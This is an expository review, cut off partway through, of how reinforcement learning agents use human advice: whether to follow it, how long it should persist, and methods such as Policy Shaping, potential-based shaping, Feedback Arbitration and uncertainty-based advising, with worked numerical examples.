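# Learning from human advice in reinforcement learning: when to follow it and how long to persist

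## Human advice in reinforcement learning and the two choices it creates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot under a program's control) learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a person who watches and helps while the agent learns. The idea is almost as old as artificial intelligence. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces it to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959, a design for a program that could learn by being told.

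Human advice can be as brief as "go right". An agent given this advice needs one rule for whether to follow it and another for how long it should keep affecting the agent's behaviour after the person stops talking.

### How an agent learns alone

Suppose a robot has to find its charging dock on a ten-by-ten grid of squares. Its state is the square it occupies, and its actions are moving up, down, left and right. Each move earns a reward of −1, and the run, or episode, ends when the robot reaches the dock, so the shortest route has the highest total reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

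Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next. For example, how the robot reached a square does not affect where "right" will take it. At the start, the robot knows neither the transitions nor the rewards.

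Q-learning, the method on which most of the work on advice builds, gets by without them. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move it corrects that estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose the robot's estimate for "right" in some square is −5. It moves right, receives −1, and lands in a square where the best action has an estimate of −2. With γ = 0.9, the new information values the move at −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8. That is 2.2 higher than the old estimate, so with α = 0.5 the robot raises its estimate by half that amount, to −3.9.

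A robot that always took the action with the highest estimate would tend to settle on the first tolerable route it found. So it has to balance exploitation, using what it has learned, against exploration, trying actions that look worse. The most common compromise is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the robot takes its highest-rated action 92.5% of the time, because the random choice is sometimes that action too. Q-learning with a table provably converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way.

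### Tables and networks

For the robot, that table has 400 entries, one for each pair of square and action. With a tabular method like this, the robot can recognise a square it has visited before, and correcting one entry does not change the other 399. Most early methods for handling advice assume both properties.

They do not carry over to larger tasks. In the version of Pac-Man used in *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), the maze has 1,293 locations, and a full state also includes the position of every ghost and every remaining food pellet, so there are too many combinations to list. Torrey and Taylor therefore estimated Q as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the nearest pellet after the proposed move. One of their agents had 16 features and another had only 7. The agent learns by adjusting the weights, and each adjustment changes the estimates for many states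 at once.

A deep Q-network (DQN) needs no hand-written features. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced it for arcade games, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes its advance as learning joystick actions directly from raw pixels. The network takes the image as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. Training reduces the gap between that estimate and the same target as before, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

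This creates two opposite difficulties in attaching advice to a state. First, the exact same image hardly ever recurs, because even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. Second, different places can look the same, which *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (Frazier and Riedl, 2019) calls perceptual aliasing. Frazier and Riedl built a game map with high walls and a hedge corridor to produce this problem. One point along a hedge looks much like another, though the right move may differ.

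### What a person can tell an agent

In a demonstration the teacher performs the task, for instance by steering the robot to its dock while the robot records the moves. Najar and Chetouani count everything a teacher communicates without performing the task as advice, but other authors define the word differently, so two narrower terms are more useful. Action advice recommends an action to take now or next, such as "turn left". Critique judges an action the agent has already taken as good or bad. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, call action advice "informative" and critique "evaluative". A teacher can also combine the two, as in "You should have gone right", which corrects a past action and names a better one, or state a general rule before training begins.

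Action advice carries more information than critique. Choosing one of the robot's four moves conveys two bits, while "good" or "bad" conveys one. Action advice also reaches the agent before it makes a mistake. But the teacher has to know the correct move in advance, whereas a critic only has to recognise a poor result. Designers mostly turn critique into an extra reward and let action advice intervene in the agent's choice of action, so the question of whether to obey arises most directly with action advice.

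### Why people advise, and why their advice is patchy

Advice is useful because learning by trial and error takes many attempts. In *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a DQN agent to find objects in mazes modelled on Minecraft. Their comparison agent, which had no teacher, acted entirely at random for its first 600 episodes and kept making some random moves, at a declining rate, until episode 2,000. That is acceptable in a simulation, but much less so for a physical robot that bumps into furniture. Advice reduces the number of pointless attempts by steering the agent towards promising actions early. It also requires little change to the learning algorithm because, as Torrey and Taylor point out, Q-learning already tolerates exploratory moves and can treat advice as unusually lucky exploration.

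People do not give advice on every step, because they get tired or distracted or have other things to do. They also make mistakes, and Lin and colleagues note that a teacher may not fully understand the task. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) adds delay as a less obvious source of error. If the person says "right" half a second late, the robot may already be in the next square, where the advice is no longer correct.

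Sensible advice can also harm learning. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave an agent a seemingly harmless rule, to go up whenever it was on a ladder, in a simple environment without threats. The agent learned markedly worse. The problem was mainly that the rule was too general, rather than that the teacher had made a mistake.

### A robot hears "right" once

Suppose a person says "right" while the robot stands in a square near the middle of the floor, and then leaves the room.

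On its first day, the robot should follow the teacher's advice almost regardless of the teacher's quality, because its own policy amounts to guessing among four moves and a teacher who is right half the time does much better. After a thousand episodes, this may change. If the robot's own choice in this square is right nine times in ten and the teacher's is right seven times in ten, following the teacher whenever they disagree loses more than it gains. The decision therefore depends on the agent's confidence, which is its estimate of how reliable its own policy is, and on the teacher's consistency, which is how often the agent believes the teacher is right. The robot can observe neither directly, so it has to estimate or assume both.

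After the robot has moved one square to the right and heard nothing more, it has to choose its next step. Under conventional methods, it drops the advice and returns to its own policy. Newtonian Action Advice, a method that treats an instruction rather like a push, keeps the robot going right for a set number of steps. This is probably what the person meant if the floor is open, but if the robot is against a wall, it loses a point per step.

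When the robot returns to the square where it was told to go right, ordinary learning often doesn't lead it to repeat the move, even though it tried "right" and updated its table. Whether it does can depend on the table's starting values, which have nothing to do with advice. Suppose every entry starts at 0. The robot obeys, receives −1, and the entry for "right" becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0 − 0) = −0.5. The other three moves are still at 0, so on its return the robot ranks the advised move last, even if the advice was perfect. If every entry instead starts at −20, lower than any total the robot could actually incur, the same update gives −19.5, which ranks "right" first. Torrey and Taylor found that agents with optimistic starting values put off repeating advised actions, so they used pessimistic values throughout their experiments.

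The more deliberate solution is to store the instruction with the square and recall it when the robot returns. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* because single-use advice forces the teacher to wait for the same situation and repeat the advice. They also warned that if the stored advice is wrong and the robot always follows it, the robot never tries the better move and so never learns the best policy. An agent that stores advice therefore also needs a way to discard it.

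The last question is whether the advice also applies to a similar square that the robot has never seen, such as another with a shelf on the left. A teacher can settle this by stating the condition, as in Bignold and colleagues' example of a car told to turn right if there is an obstacle on its left. Otherwise the agent has to judge similarity itself. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) criticise an earlier method that sorted all of a domestic robot's camera images into only four groups and reused advice within each group. With so few groups, situations that call for different actions are likely to fall into the same one.

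An agent that receives advice must choose whether to follow it and how long to persist with it, and the two choices are related. If a robot follows a mistaken instruction to move right once, it wastes a step or two, but if it stores the instruction and applies it to every square with a shelf, it can go the wrong way across a whole region of the floor. An agent that keeps advice for longer therefore has more reason to be careful about what it accepts.

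### Three kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs cover every case that meets their assumptions. The guarantee for Q-learning, for example, holds for any finite table, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This condition explains why permanent obedience is a problem. But no proof can establish that a real teacher's mistakes follow the assumed pattern, and a result about where learning ends up may not show how long it takes.

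Most of the experimental evidence comes from simulated teachers, often called oracles, which are programs that give advice in place of a person. Lin and colleagues built theirs by labelling every position and orientation in the maze with the best action. The experimenter sets the teacher's accuracy (the share of advice that is correct) and its availability (the share of steps on which it gives advice). Many studies also impose an advice budget, which limits how often or for how much of training the agent may receive advice. Torrey and Taylor had a trained agent teach another agent and capped the number of suggestions, chiefly because they hoped to teach human students one day and expected those students to lose patience. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) justifies the same cap by citing limits on communication and attention in real settings.

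Simulated teachers are attractive because an experimenter can change accuracy alone, run the training hundreds of times, and reset the teacher after each run. But the settings vary widely between studies. Frazier and Riedl's teacher gave advice on 5% or 1% of steps, while Liang and Cruz's gave it on 50%. "Accuracy" also means different things. Frazier and Riedl lowered it by mixing in random advice, and an otherwise perfect teacher that picks half its advice at random from four directions will still be right about 62% of the time. In Liang and Cruz's experiments, the adviser is itself a trained network, so perfect accuracy means that the learner always receives that network's choices, good or bad.

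A simulated teacher also needs a known solution to the task, and it behaves only in ways its programmer anticipated. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that results with simulated oracles can differ from results with people, and that researchers do not yet know which features of human feedback cause the difference. The survey also warns about simple test environments, because shaping an agent's reward through human feedback worked for all kinds of users in a gridworld but was ineffective even for experts in the platform game Infinite Mario.

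Only studies of people can show how often real teachers give advice, how often they are right, when they lose interest, and whether an agent frustrates them, but these studies tend to be small. Bignold and colleagues' comparison of action advice with critique had ten participants for each, too few to reliably detect anything but a large difference. Having the same people teach a second agent does little to help, because by then they know the task and may be bored with it.

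## What theory says about trusting advice and letting it fade

### Why wrong advice can go unnoticed

A robot that obeys a teacher makes moves it would not have chosen, and some learning algorithms work better than others under these conditions. Q-learning works well because it is off-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of acting optimally even when the robot acts differently. After each move, its update uses the highest estimate in the next square, whatever the robot does there. The teacher therefore affects which table entries the robot corrects, but not the values they approach. Sarsa, a related algorithm, is on-policy, meaning that its update uses the action the robot actually takes next, so it estimates the value of the robot's behaviour including the teacher's interference.

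Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, are stricter. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019), in *The Actor-Advisor*, explain that the plain version must draw every action from exactly the probabilities it is learning, or learning diverges. They therefore multiply the agent's probabilities by the teacher's, rescale the products to sum to 1, and train on the resulting probabilities. This works if the teacher gives every action a nonzero probability. If the teacher allows only one action, that action's rescaled probability is 1 whatever the agent's policy, so the gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing about how to act in that state.

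Q-learning has a similar problem. If the robot always obeys stored advice to go "left" where "right" is better, it never tries "right", so its entry for "right" keeps its starting value however long it trains. Bignold and colleagues considered having the agent either identify and discard wrong advice or discard all advice after a while. They rejected the first option because judging a piece of advice requires a full solution to the task, which would make a learning agent unnecessary. They therefore let all advice expire through probabilistic policy reuse, in which the agent follows stored advice with a probability that shrinks over time.

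Their argument is slightly too strong. An agent needs the full solution to be certain that advice is wrong, but it can collect useful evidence by occasionally disobeying the advice and comparing the results. Advice from a fallible teacher must therefore be able to lapse, either on a schedule or because the agent's experience outweighs it.

### Policy Shaping: letting experience outvote the teacher

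Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, developed a method in which the agent's own experience can outweigh a teacher's advice. The teacher labels actions "right" or "wrong", and the method treats these labels as evidence about which action is best instead of converting them into rewards.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Let C be the teacher's consistency, the probability that a label is correct. Suppose the teacher has called an action right r times and wrong w times. If the action really is right, the probability of those labels is C^r(1−C)^w, and if it is wrong, the probability is (1−C)^r C^w. Starting from even odds, the probability that the action is right is the first expression divided by the sum of the two. A common factor cancels, leaving only the difference Δ = r − w:

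$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With C = 0.9, one net positive judgement gives 0.9, two give 0.99, and one net negative judgement gives 0.1. With C = 0.5, the result is always 0.5 because the teacher is guessing.

Griffith and colleagues then assume that each state has only one right action, so praise for one action counts against the others. An action's weight is C raised to its Δ, times (1−C) raised to the sum of the other actions' Δs. If C is 0.9 and the teacher has praised one of two actions once, the praised action has a weight of 0.9 and the other has 0.1.

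The agent also makes its own estimate of how likely each action is to be best. It uses Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. The agent samples from these distributions many times and counts how often each action has the highest value. Policy Shaping multiplies the resulting probabilities by the teacher's weights and rescales them to sum to one.

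Suppose the agent gives the praised action a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.7. The products are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the praised action rises to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. If the agent favours the other action more strongly, at 0.98 to 0.02, the products are 0.018 and 0.098, and the praised action reaches only about 0.16. A second net positive judgement would raise it to about 0.62. With two actions, each net positive judgement multiplies the praised action's odds by C/(1−C), which is 9 here.

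Policy Shaping therefore needs no timer. The critique never expires, but as the agent gains experience, its own probabilities move towards 0 and 1, so a fixed number of judgements has less and less effect. The rule also accounts for both the agent's confidence, through its probabilities, and the teacher's consistency, through C. It extends to action advice if the teacher supplies action probabilities directly, as in Plisnier and colleagues' method.

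Griffith and colleagues argue that, given enough time, the critique alone will identify the best policy with probability 1, provided that the teacher sometimes gives feedback and C is not exactly 0.5. Even a teacher who is usually wrong is informative if the agent knows it. But the argument assumes that the person knows the right answer and that random noise occasionally corrupts the message. A person who misunderstands part of the task will make the same mistake there every time, and each repetition multiplies the odds by 9 in the wrong direction.

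The agent also has to assume a value for C. In tests on small versions of Pac-Man and the road-crossing game Frogger, with a simulated teacher whose true consistency was 0.8, assuming 0.55 made the critique almost useless. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning, but it is risky because a single mistaken "wrong" for the best action sets that action's probability to zero, and experience cannot raise it until the teacher reverses the judgement. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can produce a worse final policy, especially if feedback is rare.

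### Why critique is dangerous as a reward

Treating critique as an extra reward is simpler, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose a person once said "good" when the robot moved right from square A to square B, and the robot stored this as a bonus of 3 points for that move. Each move still loses the robot 1 point. The robot can now gain 2 points by moving right, lose 1 by moving back, and repeat. It gains 1 point per round trip and can keep doing so as long as it avoids the dock, where the episode ends.

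Agents do go in loops to collect bonuses in practice. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, cite a simulated cyclist that rode in circles to keep collecting its bonus instead of riding to its goal. Griffith and colleagues ran into infinite loops in Frogger when they turned critique into rewards above 1 point. Storing the critique makes the problem worse. Bignold and colleagues note that a stored bonus can continue indefinitely, even after the person would have stopped giving it.

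Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of reward shaping, as the practice of adding such bonuses is called, to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form starts with a potential Φ, a number for each state that expresses how promising it is. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in potential:

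$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose square A has a potential of 0 and square B a potential of 3, with γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B adds a bonus of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Moving back subtracts 3, or 2.7 after one step of discounting, so the round trip gains nothing. The potentials of later states cancel in the same way on any path, so the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ of the starting state whatever the agent does, provided that potentials are bounded and any state that ends the episode has a potential of zero. The values of all actions in a given state therefore change by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other bonus on transitions may make a worse policy look optimal.

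*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a Q-learner that receives potential-based bonuses with one that receives none but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to every Q-value for state s. Given the same experiences, both learners update their Q-values by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on differences between Q-values, as in epsilon-greedy exploration. Potential-based advice is therefore equivalent to an initial guess that learning gradually overwrites.

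Wiewiora warns that if the initial values are below the true ones, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the task to reach a goal even once. But Torrey and Taylor recommended low initial values because they make an agent repeat advised actions. Low values that help an agent keep following advice may therefore slow its learning where it has received none.

Potentials on states also cannot express advice such as "go right in this state", because they add the same amount to the value of every action in a state. Later work defined potentials on pairs of state and action, but the agent must then add the potential back when choosing an action, or the ranking of actions changes. Dynamic potential-based advice extends this work by learning a suitable potential from any bonus people give. Its inventors claimed that it left the best policy unchanged if the potential started at zero.

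Behboudian and colleagues showed that this claim is false. The current potential biases the agent's Q-values and changes during learning, so starting at zero is not enough. In a four-square grid, with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal, the agent never settled on the best policy. Correcting for the current potential fixed this, but the corrected agent learned more slowly with good advice than an agent with no advice.

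Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns ordinary Q-values and, separately, an estimate G(s, a) of how much approval from the adviser will follow an action. It then picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \xi\,G(s,a)$$

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/N after each episode until it reaches 0. After N episodes the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner, and it converges under the usual conditions for Sarsa, however bad the advice was. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still describes PIES as converging to an optimal policy even when the advice is misleading.

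The proof works because the advice eventually disappears, and it does not help with choosing N. In the four-square grid, Behboudian and colleagues used N = 50 for good advice and N = 5 for bad advice, after trying several values for each. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is cannot make that choice in advance. The right speed of fading also depends on the task. When Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to 33,360 states, three competing methods with fading influence had almost no effect at their old settings, because their influence faded long before the agent had learned the game. Policy Shaping still helped, because C describes the teacher and does not depend on task size.

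### Two earlier ways to end advice

Researchers working on simulated robot soccer had already tried both a schedule and a form of unlearning. In *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression* (Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues, 2005), a person writes rules such as "prefer shooting to passing when within 15 metres of the goal and the angle past the goalkeeper is at least 25 degrees". The agent fits its Q-values to its experience by solving an optimisation problem. Each rule is a soft constraint in that problem, so the agent can violate it but incurs a penalty.

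The penalty weights start at 10 and 100, and both shrink as e^(−games/2500). They halve about every 1,730 games, and after 25,000 games the larger one is below 0.005. The agent therefore needs a lot of contrary data to depart from a rule early on, but hardly any later. Because every rule follows the same schedule, good rules lose influence as quickly as bad ones.

In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) kept the weight of advice constant throughout training. When a rule applies, their agent adds 2.0 to the value of a recommended action or subtracts 2.0 from that of a discouraged one. A separate learned component supplies the rest of the value, so the agent can learn to cancel the effect of bad advice. Suppose holding the ball is really worth 9 and passing is worth 10, but the rule recommends holding. The agent holds, learns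 that the total should be 9, and adjusts the learned part to 7. Once it has also learned that passing is worth 10, it passes, even though the rule still adds 2.0 to the value of holding.

If the values were stored in a table, this would be the same as starting the recommended action's entry 2 points higher, so it is closely related to Wiewiora's result. Its advantage is that advice loses influence only where the agent has evidence against it, and keeps its influence in situations the agent has rarely seen. But Kuhlmann and colleagues tested only advice that seemed sensible to them, so their experiments show little about how quickly an agent unlearns seriously wrong advice. Because the bonus is fixed, its effect also depends on the scale of the values. Two points has little influence on the agent's choice if values differ by 20, but nearly determines it if they differ by 0.2.

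### Guarantees for imperfect advisers

Another way to make advice safe is to let it affect only the order in which the agent explores. *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2017) does this with R-MAX, an algorithm that learns a model of the task by seeking out transitions it has not yet tried. R-MAX normally heads for the nearest untried transition, but with advice such as "get the key, then go to the door", it heads for one that seems to bring it closer to following the advice.

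The agent keeps exploring until it has tried everything it can reach, so it eventually finds an optimal policy if actions have predictable results, and a near-optimal one otherwise. This guarantee holds even when the advice is bad, though the quality of the advice affects how quickly the agent learns. In one grid world, advice to fetch the key helped the agent find a decent policy quickly, but it took longer to reach the best policy than an agent without advice. The method requires a set of states small enough to explore completely and a rough estimate of how far each action is from satisfying the advice.

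Guarantees about regret cover the reward an agent loses while learning as well as how well it performs in the end. Regret is the reward the agent would have earned by acting optimally from the start, minus what it actually earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If it grows in proportion to the number of steps, the average loss stays roughly constant because the agent keeps making mistakes.

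Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, proved regret bounds for an agent that receives predicted Q-values for every state and action before it starts. Their simplest case has a single state and A possible actions. The predictions help if they do not underrate the best action. Overrating a wrong action is a smaller problem, because the agent tries it, gets less reward than predicted and corrects the estimate. But if the predictions underrate the best action and are accurate for the others, an agent that trusts them can pick the second-best action forever, like the robot that never tries "right", and its regret then grows in proportion to time.

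Their solution is to ignore the predictions for an initial share λ of the T steps and explore normally. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds on regret are:

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{G}|\,T} + \sqrt{\lambda A T} \;\;\text{(best action not underrated)}, \qquad \sqrt{A T/\lambda} \;\;\text{(any predictions)}$$

Here |𝒢| is the number of wrong actions whose predicted reward is at least as high as the best action's true reward. With λ = 0.01, the exploration term in the first bound is a tenth of √(AT), while the second bound is ten times √(AT). Choosing a smaller λ places more trust in the adviser and weakens the guarantee if that trust is misplaced. Golowich and Moitra extend the result to tasks with many states, where errors can build up over several steps and the agent has to decide separately for each state when to stop exploring. The result still requires a table, and few human teachers could supply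 a number for every entry.

Other guarantees compare the agent with its advisers instead of with the best possible policy. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024) studies a learner that gets advice from several experts and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them. The guarantee holds even if all the experts are bad, but the learner may then do badly too. With only one teacher the comparison is trivial, because an agent that always follows the advice has zero regret by this measure. The setting is also a bandit problem, in which an action earns a reward but does not affect the next situation, so it leaves out most of the harm a robot's wrong turn can do through the situations that follow.

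The pattern of an adviser's mistakes can matter as much as their number. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated two kinds of unreliable expert. One sometimes chose at random among the wrong actions, and at worst its data gave the learner no benefit. The other sometimes acted as though it were in a world with different rewards. When it did this most of the time, the learner did worse than if it had started with no information. A person who has misunderstood the task is more like the second expert than the first, which is a reason to be cautious about guarantees that treat human error as random noise.

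### What the advice is for

All the results that compare an agent with the optimal policy treat the reward function as the final measure of good behavior. Krening (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, questions this by distinguishing two purposes of advice, shortening training and telling the agent how the person wants the task done.

Suppose a person tells the robot to go around a rug, which takes two extra moves. The reward function counts only moves, so this route scores 2 points lower. The advice was wrong if it was meant to speed up learning, and the robot should eventually drop it. But if the person wants to keep the rug clean, the advice was right and the reward function was incomplete. Behboudian and colleagues require an ideal method to leave the optimal policy unchanged, which guarantees that the robot will end up driving across the rug even when the person wants it kept clean.

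Krening argues that people in this position may feel that the agent has disregarded their instructions and that they cannot control it. Newtonian Action Advice therefore follows stored advice in the states it covers until the person replaces it, and uses reinforcement learning everywhere else. Krening accepts that this policy may earn slightly less reward. But the approach also makes the person responsible for finding mistakes, and someone who gives a bad instruction and then leaves cannot correct it.

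The person teaching usually can't add the rug to the reward function because, as Krening points out, the experimenter writes that function beforehand in most of this research. An agent that sees only the rewards also can't tell whether advice reflects a preference or a mistake. Advice that lowers the reward by 2 points produces the same data in either case, so a better fading schedule would not separate the two.

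Someone has to tell the agent which kind of advice it has received. In their method, Plisnier and colleagues use soft advice, which the agent can learn to ignore, for human teachers and rules of thumb, and reserve absolute directives for safety. In their example, a robot is on a table and a backup policy turns it away from the edge. The zero gradient is useful there because the robot does not need to learn what lies beyond the edge, and obeying the directive does not disturb what it has learned elsewhere. A preference about a rug falls between these cases because it is not a matter of safety, but the person still does not want the robot to stop following it.

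## Simulated teachers: using confidence to decide whether to follow

In Policy Shaping, an agent's experience can override a teacher's advice because the agent stores a probability distribution for every Q-value in its table. A deep Q-network outputs only a single number for each action, such as −4 for "right", and it could output the same number after thousands of visits or almost none. An agent that relies on such a network therefore needs a separate measure of confidence to decide whether to follow advice. Lin and colleagues derived this measure from the network's training error.

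### How Feedback Arbitration works

Their method, Feedback Arbitration, adds a component called an arbiter to a DQN agent. On each step the arbiter chooses among a random action, the action with the highest value estimate from the network, and the teacher's advice. A program produces this advice by querying the teacher about whether each possible action would be good or bad in the current state, then picking at random among the good ones. The arbiter chooses using three checks, each of which passes with some probability.

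When the exploration check passes, the agent acts at random and uses neither its network nor its teacher's advice. The probability of this is 1 for the first 600 episodes, then falls exponentially to 0.1 at episode 1,300 and 0.01 by episode 2,000. The agent therefore ignores its teacher completely for the first 600 episodes, when it has learned least and advice would help most.

The confidence check compares the network's current loss, l, with the highest loss so far, l_max. The loss is the average squared gap between the network's Q-values and the targets it is learning to match. A slightly rearranged version of Lin and colleagues' formula is:

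$$p = \frac{1}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(l/l_{\max})}$$

Here p is the probability that the network turns to the teacher. When the loss is at its highest, the logarithm is 0 and p is 1, so the network always defers. At a tenth of the highest loss p is about 0.46, and at a hundredth it is 0.30. Because p depends on a logarithm, it falls very slowly, and the loss would have to shrink to about one 66-millionth of its maximum for p to reach 0.10. A single unusually large error early in training also raises l_max permanently, which makes every later loss small by comparison.

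Frazier and Riedl, who later compared the method with Newtonian Action Advice in Minecraft, replaced the chance with a fixed cut-off. Their agent follows its own policy only when the formula gives 0.25 or less, which requires a loss below about 0.25% of the maximum. Until then, it follows any recent advice that is waiting. Their printed formula has the −1 inside the square root, presumably a misprint, since this makes the quantity under the root negative for any loss below the maximum.

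The consensus check is meant to catch unreliable teachers. It keeps a running value that rises when the teacher and the network choose the same action and falls when they differ. The arbiter relies more on the network as this value falls. As printed, the rule for an agreement starts from max(1, previous value), so a single agreement would push the value above 1, which is impossible for a probability, and erase any history of disagreement. "Max" looks like a typo for "min", which would cap the value.

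With "min", the check is very lenient. Above one half, each agreement raises the value by about 0.3% and each disagreement lowers it by about as much, so a teacher would have to disagree with the network some 230 times in a row to bring it from 1 to one half. Below one half, an agreement changes the value about five times as much as a disagreement. The value therefore climbs towards 1 if the teacher and network agree on more than half of the steps, hovers around one half if they agree on between one sixth and one half of them, and falls towards zero only if they agree less often. With four actions, chance alone would produce agreement on a quarter of the steps, enough to keep the value around one half.

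A bigger problem is that the check measures how often the teacher agrees with the network, not how often the teacher is right. An untrained network will disagree with a perfect teacher on most steps, and the check counts those disagreements against the teacher.

### Results in two mazes

Lin and colleagues tested the method in a Minecraft-like world, where the agent lost 1 point per step and earned 100 for finding and picking up an object. They used an easy map and a hard one with more and deeper dead ends, and averaged each result over 20 training sessions.

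With a perfect teacher, advice made no difference on the easy map, because the agent could find the best route without help. On the hard map, the advised agent learned faster and its results varied much less. The agent without a teacher sometimes found a good route by chance but often ran out of time. However, the agents differed in their exploration schedules as well as in having a teacher. At episode 1,300, the unadvised agent still made about half its moves at random, compared with a tenth for the advised agent. Lin and colleagues chose the slower schedule because it improved the unadvised agent's results, so this probably did not bias the comparison towards advice.

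When Lin and colleagues lowered the teacher's accuracy to 50%, the advised agent did about as well as the unadvised one. They describe this level as random feedback, which makes sense if the teacher labels each action good or bad at random. The result is reassuring about safety because worthless advice did no lasting harm.

The consensus check did not contribute to this. It slightly slowed learning with a perfect teacher, and as the teacher's accuracy fell, it seemed to cancel the benefit of advice. Lin and colleagues caution that a few timed-out runs can lower an average, and that their faulty teacher gave implausible advice, such as telling the agent to keep walking into a wall. Still, the check was designed for unreliable teachers and gave no clear help with them, and Frazier and Riedl left it out. The confidence check is more likely what protects the agent. It uses no information about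 the teacher, so as the loss falls, the agent listens less to good and bad teachers alike.

### Why a low loss can mislead

Suppose the robot from the earlier examples has trained for weeks in the kitchen and enters the hallway for the first time. Its network's loss is averaged over remembered moves, nearly all of them from the kitchen. The loss is therefore low, and the arbiter relies on the network in a place the robot has never seen. The arbiter needs a measure of the network's reliability in the current state, but the loss measures its fit to past experience.

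The loss can be low when the agent has learned nothing. If the only reward is for reaching the dock, and the robot has never reached it, a network that outputs 0 for every action has no error, because every target is 0 + γ × 0. The loss can also stay high in a state the agent knows well. On a slippery floor where "right" works three times in four, the network may have learned the correct average, but individual outcomes will still differ from it.

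Frazier and Riedl's formula uses the losses of the actions available in the current state, which is closer to what the agent needs. But an action's loss depends on the reward and the next state, which the agent does not know until it acts.

A better measure would separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of experience and shrinks as the agent learns, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as a slippery floor, and does not. A teacher can help only with epistemic uncertainty.

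### Measuring disagreement between estimates

Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, estimate epistemic uncertainty by giving the network several output layers, called heads. Each head makes its own estimate of every Q-value. The heads start with different random weights and can train on different samples of the agent's experience. In familiar states they have all learned from plenty of data and give similar values, while in unfamiliar states nothing has pulled them together. With h heads and a set of actions A, the uncertainty in state s is the variance across heads, averaged over actions:

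$$\mu(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathrm{Var}\,[\,Q_1(s,a), \ldots, Q_h(s,a)\,]$$

Suppose five heads estimate the value of "right" as −2, −3, −4, −5 and −6. The variance of these estimates is 2. After more training, the estimates might be −3.8, −3.9, −4.0, −4.1 and −4.2, with a variance of 0.02. The average is −4 both times, so an ordinary network could output the same number before and after the extra training.

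If μ(s) is above a threshold and the teacher is available, the agent asks for advice and follows it. Otherwise it explores as usual. Da Silva and colleagues call this method Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP). The agent learns from an advised move just as it would from its own, so it can end up better than its teacher.

The experiments compared RCMP with random advice, no advice, and importance advising, in which the teacher gives advice when its Q-values for the best and worst actions are far apart. The first test was a small grid with holes, where any move from a square next to a hole had a 25% chance of ending in it. The teacher was optimal and could advise on up to 700 steps over 1,000 episodes. Once the RCMP agent's uncertainty passed 0.11, the agent followed the teacher until the episode ended.

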